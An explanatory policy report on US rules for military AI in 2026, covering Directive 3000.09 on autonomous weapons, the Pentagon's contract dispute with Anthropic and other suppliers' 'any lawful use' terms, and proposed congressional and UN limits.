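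With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator has to select either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Every tank of a certain model would be too broad a group. The weapon may do nearly everything else by itself, including finding and identifying possible targets, deciding which selected target to hit first and when to fire.

The boundary can become unclear during an attack. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. If it may, the software has to identify which tanks belonged to the group that a person chose.

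Classification also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide on each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. If a new way of using such a weapon would require senior approval, regional commanders must get that approval before making the change.

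In its best-known phrase, the directive requires the design of every weapon it covers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term", because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. Judgment also differs from control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but the weapon can then operate on its own.

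Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy any air defense radar it finds within a ten-kilometer square over the next two hours. The officer exercises judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, though not the individual radars. Whether that is enough would depend on facts such as the presence of a civilian airport radar inside the square.

This flexibility helps because some decisions allow much less time than others. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has seconds to fire, while a planned strike on a bridge can wait for days, so a rule strict enough for the strike could keep the gun from firing in time. But the flexibility also means that people outside the Pentagon can hardly tell when someone has broken the rule. Campaigners for treaty limits prefer "meaningful human control", a stricter standard that also lacks an agreed definition.

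The testing duties are more concrete and apply to semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for example by putting out decoys. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system and switch its functions on and off. After the first operational tests, the military must test changes to the software and watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests.

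The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for the military to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting its objectives. According to the directive, the lowest possible risk would mean never attacking anything. Officials have to decide what risk is acceptable for each weapon.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon both before formal development and before the forces put it into use, unless it belongs to one of a few exempt groups. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes staff from the Pentagon's legal,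 testing and AI offices supports the officials.

At the first review, the three check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that test plans exist. At the second, they look at the test results, the training and the controls. Each time, lawyers must have reviewed the weapon. The weapon needs a new review if engineers later make a substantial change to the algorithms, or if the forces want to use it on a substantially different kind of target.

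The examples in this table follow from the directive's categories.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks vehicles it selects itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Missile that homes in on a tank chosen by an operator | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that protects a deployed robot boat from enemy drones | Yes | No |
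| Autonomous jammer that disrupts equipment without destroying it | Yes | No |
| Mine | No | No |
| Autonomous hacking tool | No | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
| Software that ranks targets for a commander | No | No |

The exemptions for supervised defensive weapons cover only attacks on "materiel", or equipment such as missiles and drones, so a supervised gun that selected human targets would need the review. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

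### Whether the directive changed in 2026

In his June memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about September 3, to update the directive, and ordered a yearly review of it. No new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must also tell Congress about any waiver. No waiver is publicly known, but these notices need not be public.

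Other targeting rules did change. In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a chapter on the future that predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, people would move from being in the loop to being on it. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is more than the directive requires.

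On September 28, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing each weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Avoiding duplicate work is sensible, and the memo does not change the rules on operational use. But it shows that the secretary can change how much time reviewers have without changing the directive.

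### A policy that the executive can change

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it without approval from outside the executive branch. The Pentagon's 2021 memo, which set out six tenets for responsible AI, is weaker still. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of AI projects for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, said the memo was "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Trump's June memorandum promises to respect the Constitution and civil liberties, but it also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the promise "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

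Human Rights Watch (2023) raised similar concerns after the directive's last revision. It asked for transparent reviews, few waivers and limits written into national law. It also pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

Some of the reviewers also have orders to move fast. As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and Hegseth's January memo put him in charge of the board that removes barriers to AI. The under secretary for acquisition must approve the weapon before use, and Hegseth told that official to write the "any lawful use" clause.

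Defenders of the Pentagon's view have good replies. A company can change its usage policy even more easily than the Pentagon can change a directive, and Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions during the negotiations. The executive branch also can't repeal limits set by statute, such as the federal law that makes grave violations of the law of war a crime. Congress could write the directive into law or cut off money for certain weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Officials also need some freedom to revise rules that predate today's AI.

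These replies are most convincing for the worst abuses, since a deliberate attack on civilians remains a crime whatever the directive says. They are less convincing for duties that exist mainly because of the directive, such as the senior approvals required before an autonomous weapon enters use. The argument that voters can remove the officials in charge is also weaker when voters don't hear about changes. The new targeting doctrine was about two months old when Bloomberg reported on it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

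### Software outside the directive

In the clinic case, the directive would not have required anyone to test the software that put the building on the target list, because that software is not a weapon. If the staff had then sent a guided missile, it would have had to meet the directive's standards, but it could have met them and still hit the wrong building, because the error was in the target list.

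This gap matters more as AI takes over more of the work before a strike. Just Security argues that autonomy may come to lie mainly in the network connecting the weapons, and that policies focused on single weapons would miss much of it. Agent Network, Hegseth's project for managing battles, could raise this problem soon. If an agent gathers the evidence, drafts the plan and suggests the weapon, a person would make only the final decision, and the directive would cover only the weapon.

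Those who hold this view reply that software that lists targets does not need a weapons policy because a person still decides. The commander must obey the law of war and follow the rules on verifying targets and estimating civilian harm, whether an analyst or a machine produced the list. The new doctrine, as quoted by Bloomberg, keeps commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area and adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles also apply to its AI in general, including office software.

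The strength of this reply depends on whether the person who approves a strike can find the machine's mistakes. Even if people usually can, it would make sense to give target-ranking software the same kind of testing as a homing missile. A missile with a faulty sensor might hit one wrong target, but a fault in the ranking software can affect every strike planned with it. Such testing is compatible with the democratic argument, since the Pentagon could extend the testing duties to this software on its own authority.

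### What "lawful" leaves open

"Any lawful use" can limit the military only where the law sets limits. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service, though it had ordered work on a framework for assessing them. The older, more general law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, but it sets no maximum error rate for software and no minimum time for a person to check the result. If a staff spends 20 seconds on each name on a machine-made list, two competent military lawyers could cite the same rule and disagree about whether that is enough.

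Supporters of the Pentagon's view answer that general rules are supposed to cover new technology. The duty to take feasible precautions has applied to radar, satellites and guided bombs without a new treaty for each. Lawyers also review new weapons before the military buys them. Supporters argue that if AI does create a gap in the rules, elected lawmakers should close it, and that a software company has no authority to do so just because lawmakers haven't acted.

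That is a fair answer to who should write the missing rules, but it does not settle what "lawful" means until someone writes them. For now, the Pentagon's own lawyers mostly decide, because US courts have usually declined to review targeting decisions. In practice, the clause permits any use that the customer's lawyers consider lawful. A supplier that has signed it could still object that a particular use breaks the law, but it would often have no way of knowing about the use, since much of the work is classified and the supplier's part may end when it hands over the model.

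## The view that AI companies should keep some limits on their models

If "lawful" means whatever the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful, a company that wants a firmer limit has to write it into the contract. Supporters of such limits argue that a developer knows best how its model fails, that some uses demand more than the model can reliably do, that lawmakers can take years to respond to a new capability, and that any seller may decline to supply a product for a particular use. They don't ask for companies to choose targets or approve strikes.

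The argument from knowledge rests on how developers make language models. Engineers train a model on text and then test it to find out what it does, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that such models can depart from their developers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data. The risk is greater when a model acts with little or no supervision.

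Supervision matters because small errors add up. Suppose a weapon must get ten steps right in a row, such as reading a sensor and checking that nobody has walked into the area, and its model gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are unrelated and nobody corrects them, the weapon gets all ten right only about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A person who checks partway through might catch some of the errors.

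The Pentagon can answer that it has relevant knowledge too, because it tests each new model before use and Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude afterwards. The developer is the better judge of how a model tends to fail, while the military knows more about the harm a failure would do in a given mission. This is a stronger argument for a duty to warn the military than for a right to forbid uses. Supporters of developer limits reply that if the military ignores the warning, the developer may still refuse to sell the model for that use.

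### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's main filing in the appeals court in Washington. But the version for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. By the end of the negotiations, only the limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans remained.

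Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained both restrictions. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that nobody has built the necessary guardrails. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. The restriction on fully autonomous weapons could therefore end once the technology improves.

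He gave similar reasons in private emails. On January 15 he told Under Secretary Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. An edge case is an unusual situation in which a system may behave unexpectedly.

The surveillance restriction has a different basis. Amodei accepted that some mass surveillance may be legal today, but said this was because the law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but AI can automatically piece together the records of millions of people, which analysts could never have done by hand.

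Amodei also raised a technical concern with Michael, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But his main concern was political. In a January essay, he had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. A more accurate model would not remove the political concern and might make it worse.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to spy on Americans and that existing law settled the matter. Anthropic denies Michael's claim that it asked for a role in approving operations. It told the appeals court that the Pentagon had known about and accepted the company's limits for more than a year, and that Amodei knew of no case in which they had obstructed an operation.

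### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said the company shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, but the contract terms it quotes are narrower than those lines. The contract permits use "for all lawful purposes".

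| OpenAI's stated red line | Contract wording it published | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Any autonomous weapon for which no rule requires human control |
| No mass surveillance of Americans | The model "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Unintended collection |
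| No high-stakes automated decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Any decision for which no rule requires approval |

The condition about human control matters most. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this condition might not stop OpenAI's model from directing an autonomous weapon that had passed its senior reviews, whereas Anthropic's restriction would have. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes the same difference, reporting that Anthropic wanted bans that applied even to uses the government considered legal.

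OpenAI responds that the contract is only one layer of its safeguards. It provides its models only through the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. It also says that it controls its own safety stack and that its security-cleared employees stay involved. However well these measures work in practice, OpenAI relied partly on engineering, whereas Anthropic relied on a contractual ban.

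Each company considered the other's protection weak. OpenAI wrote that other labs had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

OpenAI also says its contract refers to the laws and policies on weapons and surveillance as they stood at signing, so a later change could not loosen the terms. The published wording supports this for the directive's testing duties, because it cites the version dated January 25, 2023. The clause on human control does not specify a date, so it could be read as following whatever policy is in force.

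The surveillance terms changed within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the original text covered only "private information", which left out location and browsing data bought from brokers. After heavy criticism, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract, and OpenAI published the new wording on March 2. Altman conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services unless the two sides modified the contract.

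On surveillance, OpenAI obtained something close to what Anthropic had wanted, even for data that the government may lawfully buy. But the new clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that the law is the reason for the ban or that the ban goes no further than the law.

The full contract is not public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The OpenAI amendment of February 27 has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

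Another document in that release called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. The Pentagon now says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. Neither side had released the final version when The Intercept published its report.

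### What the other suppliers accepted

Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon put its Gemini models to "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes some of the terms, as reported by The Information. The two parties agree that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

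"Should not" is weaker than "shall not", which contracts usually use to impose a duty. The Decoder reports that legal experts considered the safety clauses toothless. Google says it still supports the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

Google also set a limit by withdrawing from a project. After an internal ethics review, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reports. A company that declines a project does not need the customer to accept any restriction, but it gains no influence over what the winner builds.

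xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, accepted "any lawful use" as well, according to Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*. No restriction on autonomous weapons in its contract is publicly known.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Some mainly supply computing infrastructure. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the terms beyond "lawful operational use". She requested the full text of every contract and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms it had refused Anthropic. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether some of the eight negotiated limits in private.

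### What employees argued

Many employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Nearly 900 people signed it, according to Fortune (2026). Workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies joined similar appeals.

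Some of the Google and OpenAI employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They argued on technical grounds that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", as Newswav quotes it. The signers included Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind. The brief gives Anthropic's claim about reliability some support from people who build competing models, but they signed in a personal capacity and were offering an opinion rather than test results.

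Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, objecting to surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorization.

In April more than 580 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, but Google signed its contract anyway. The employees wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their argument goes further than Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains that classified networks have no connection to outside systems, so Google could not monitor how the Pentagon used its models there. If that is right, Google would have to trust the Pentagon to obey any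 ban in the contract, and the only limit Google could enforce itself would be to refuse the work.

### Companies without a mandate

When Hegseth announced the designation, he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Some critics of military AI have a related concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that states are responsible for decisions in war, including which guardrails constrain their forces. Khlaaf finds it worrying that private corporations now make some of these decisions.

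Supporters of developer limits reply that a contract term binds the Pentagon only if the Pentagon signs it. Officials who answer to an elected president can reject the term and buy from someone else. Anthropic told the appeals court that if the two sides could not agree, they should not work together, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Commanders also know about a fixed term in advance and can plan around it, unlike a veto during an operation.

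This reply is good as long as switching is easy. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude while Claude was supporting a war. A customer that cannot leave quickly is less free to reject a term than the reply assumes, at least once the system is in use. The problem is smaller if the parties agree on the limits before the armed forces depend on the model.

The democratic objection also applies more strongly to surveillance than to weapons. A developer has special knowledge of whether its model can tell a soldier from a farmer, but not of whether the government should be allowed to buy location data, which is a policy question. The best defense of Anthropic's surveillance limit is that it only withholds the company's help, and the government can still do whatever the law allows with other tools.

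### Competition between suppliers

If one company keeps a limit and its competitor does not, the customer can buy from the competitor, and the limit protects only the first company's conscience and reputation. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the number of AI suppliers cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight.

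Pentagon officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon was adding suppliers to avoid depending on one company. Both motives are plausible, and the deals affect Anthropic's bargaining power the same way in either case.

Developers that want limits have a weak bargaining position because the US armed forces are a single customer that wants the same "any lawful use" clause from every supplier. A developer that they turn down has no other US military to sell to. Reflection's plans could weaken suppliers further. DW describes the company as a maker of open-source AI, and once a company publishes a model's weights, the Pentagon can run and alter the model without asking.

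Defenders of developer limits point out that Anthropic has done well outside the military. In October it signed a new agreement to supply civilian agencies and state and local governments at a 40 percent discount, so price may explain part of the agreement's appeal. Weekly users of Claude for Government have risen about eightfold since February, according to company figures in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. This growth shows that a company can keep its limits and prosper, but it doesn't restore those limits in military systems.

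Public pressure can also push companies toward stricter terms. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance clause after three days of criticism, though it needed the Pentagon's consent. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, as the employees' letter urged, the Pentagon would have had far fewer alternatives. But competitors who jointly fix their terms of sale may face antitrust challenges, and any one of them can gain by accepting a contract without the limits.

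The evidence so far supports the objection, at least for weapons. Nine weeks after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for lawful use on the Pentagon's classified networks. None is publicly known to have obtained a binding ban on autonomous weapons that is stricter than existing law and policy.

### The targeting work that two limits leave out

Anthropic's two restrictions would have covered little of the targeting cycle even if every supplier had adopted them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US forces used Claude to generate and rank the targets on the list Maven produced on the first day of the war with Iran. Both restrictions were in Anthropic's policy at the time, but neither prohibited this work as long as people approved the strikes. In the clinic example, Claude could have put the building on the target list without violating either restriction.

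Anthropic's argument about reliability seems to apply to more uses than its restriction covers. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which leading models made up answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and targeting software gives a model current data, so the figures do not show how often Maven was wrong. But a false statement about a building is dangerous in a target file, just as it is when an autonomous weapon acts on it. Google's contract at least mentions target selection among the uses that need human oversight, though in the same weak "should not" clause.

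Supporters can answer that the limits are narrow on purpose. A company that restricted target lists, damage estimates and choices of weapon would come much closer to running military operations, which is what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting. Adding limits to meet the objection that developers do too little would therefore strengthen the objection that they have no mandate.

They can also defend Anthropic's decision to draw the line at fully autonomous weapons. An officer can reject a target that software recommends, but a fully autonomous weapon removes that check. This line is sensible if officers do catch the software's mistakes. If they usually approve whatever appears on the screen, the two situations are much more alike than Anthropic's policy implies.

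## The view that legislatures and treaties should set the limits

Supporters of a third view want legislatures to set these limits in statutes and governments to agree on them in treaties. They argue that neither a department nor a company should settle the limits, because Pentagon directives and contracts can both change without a public vote.

Supporters of this view agree with the Pentagon that elected officials should decide, but Congress is elected too, and the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. They also share Anthropic's concern that existing law has gaps. A statute would apply to every supplier, so no company could win a contract by offering looser terms than its competitors.

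The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports on a Senate hearing in May, where Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its policy, Directive 3000.09, "was not designed to contemplate". The group that develops these weapons had $225 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested $55 billion for 2027. Under Secretary Emil Michael replied to Ernst that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and would probably change more frequently than in the past. Congress would have to approve such changes if the rules were in a statute.

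Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, called legal limits on lethal AI a "legal, moral, ethical imperative" in an interview with Small Wars Journal (2026). He considers Maven a strong asset but wants rules on its use and on who is accountable for misuse.

### What US law already requires

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set policy for the Pentagon and authorize its spending. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few bills that must pass, which makes it a convenient place for rules on AI. The last three acts created these duties:

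| Act for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brief the defense committees on any change to Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days |
| 2025 | Report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and fields | Yearly, through 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Report each waiver of the directive, with the reason and expected duration | Within 30 days |
| 2026, section 1513 | Write security standards for AI systems and apply them to contractors | Status update due June 2026 |
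| 2026, section 1533 | Write a framework for assessing AI models, then assess its major AI systems | June 2027, then January 2028 |
| 2026, section 1535 | Set up a committee of senior officials to draft policy on advanced AI | Report due January 31, 2027 |

Nearly all of these duties involve writing or reporting, and none sets out what a staff must check before a strike. The yearly reports must list weapons that officials rejected as well as those they approved, according to DefenseScoop. They must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. Lawmakers can use the reports to ask questions, but a weapon may already be in use by the time a committee reads about it.

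Section 1533 is the provision most likely to affect target-list software. It covers AI systems with at least 500 Pentagon users a year, which should include Maven, since thousands of people use it. But Congress set no minimum level of performance, so the team that writes the framework can decide how many errors are acceptable, much as officials already do for weapons. Basumallik and colleagues add that the 500-user threshold could exclude some of the most powerful systems if only a small group has access to them.

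The committee on advanced AI must propose guardrails that preserve human decision-making. It has no staff or budget of its own and only has to meet once every three months. As of June 30, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April 1 deadline, but the law doesn't require an announcement.

### What Congress proposed for fiscal year 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in the draft it finished on June 10. According to Arms Control Today, the text would require engineers to give operators a way to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and a central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.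 In its own summary, the committee says the provision would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law.

The testing office might struggle with the extra work, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

Much of the text comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee changed some of the wording, but the bill shows how hard it is to turn a principle into a binding rule. It would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a flexible phrase taken from the directive. Putting that phrase in a statute would make it harder to repeal but not much clearer.

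The bill would also let the Pentagon use a weapon without continuous supervision if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and told the defense committees. Any one of those committees could object within 30 days. This is a real check because Congress would hear about the weapon before its use. Another clause bans tracking people in the United States without a warrant, but it exempts activities that comply with "applicable provisions of law", so it might permit the purchases of location data that worried Anthropic.

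It is unclear how the bill treats target-list software. The bill applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which seems to cover such software. But it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven is one of these. The bill also sorts weapons by the danger to human life if they fail, but other AI mainly by the danger to private data and to the mission. Software that put a clinic on a target list might therefore count as low risk if the error didn't disrupt the rest of the campaign.

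Other bills define the problem differently. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), by Senator Adam Schiff, covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by themselves. This would include more systems than the directive's definition, which requires a weapon to both select and engage targets. In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026). It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defense, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Oversight alone would be enough, so a person could be on the loop rather than in it.

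For the first five years, the House bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Of all these proposals, this one comes closest to addressing the mistake in the clinic example, but it could still fail to catch it. The old intelligence database does not use AI, so a staff could have complied by looking the building up there and found the same four-year-old label. The rule would work better if it also required the source to be recent and independent of the data the AI used.

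*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require proof of a system's robustness before the Pentagon awards a contract. The seller would list known failures, suitable uses and representative training data in a standard document called a model card. A buyer could then see, for example, that nobody had tested the software on buildings whose use had changed.

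### Which provisions survived

The House passed its version of the defense act on July 22, largely along party lines. The bill includes a program to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House committee's draft also directed the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within a year and to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. That draft left the Pentagon more freedom than the Senate's did.

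The final text did not appear to be public on December 5, so nobody outside the negotiations could yet tell which of these provisions had survived. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's bill in July because of the war with Iran and the overall level of spending. On December 3, Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a combined bill that might include the defense act, and said the text could come out that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Government funding was due to run out on December 11.

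A statute may pass with little public debate. If leaders publish a long bill a few days before the vote, citizens have little chance to react to a changed definition of autonomous weapons. But a statute still leaves a public text and a record of who voted for it, which a classified contract does not.

The proposals could return next year if negotiators dropped them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The committee's Republican majority had already accepted most of Reed and Coons's language, so the proposals have some support in both parties.

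### Human control of nuclear weapons

US law is clearer about nuclear weapons, though it contains no general ban on AI. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy doesn't set a penalty or prescribe how to test the systems involved.

The Senate committee's draft would turn part of that policy into a prohibition. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as quoted in Arms Control Today. The draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

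The two limits apply at different steps. A ban on launch decisions by AI requires a person to approve the launch, but software could still recommend targets to that person. The ban also would not cover warning software that misidentifies a satellite launch as an attack. A president with a few minutes to decide could have full legal control and still rely on a false report.

### The decision in Geneva

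The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others accept. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly done this, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

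The previous review conference, in December 2021, referred the subject back to experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that governments agreed only to recognize principles from 2019, including that people remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times. Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

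On November 21, 2026, the next review conference agreed to start drafting an instrument. A group of government experts has two years to develop it and recommend what legal force it should have, so a binding protocol is possible but not certain, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose a weaker word than "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it. The conference president said the work would distinguish weapons that international humanitarian law can prohibit from those that states may use under regulation.

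Even if the experts finish on time in 2028 and recommend a protocol, the member states would have to adopt it by consensus, and it would then bind only the states that accept it. Because the talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, they also seem unlikely to produce rules for software that ranks targets for a commander.

### The Red Cross and the voluntary declarations

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants binding rules that ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. States could use other autonomous weapons under limits such as the type of target and the area and duration of the attack. After the Geneva decision, the organization told governments that they had missed an opportunity, Anews reports.

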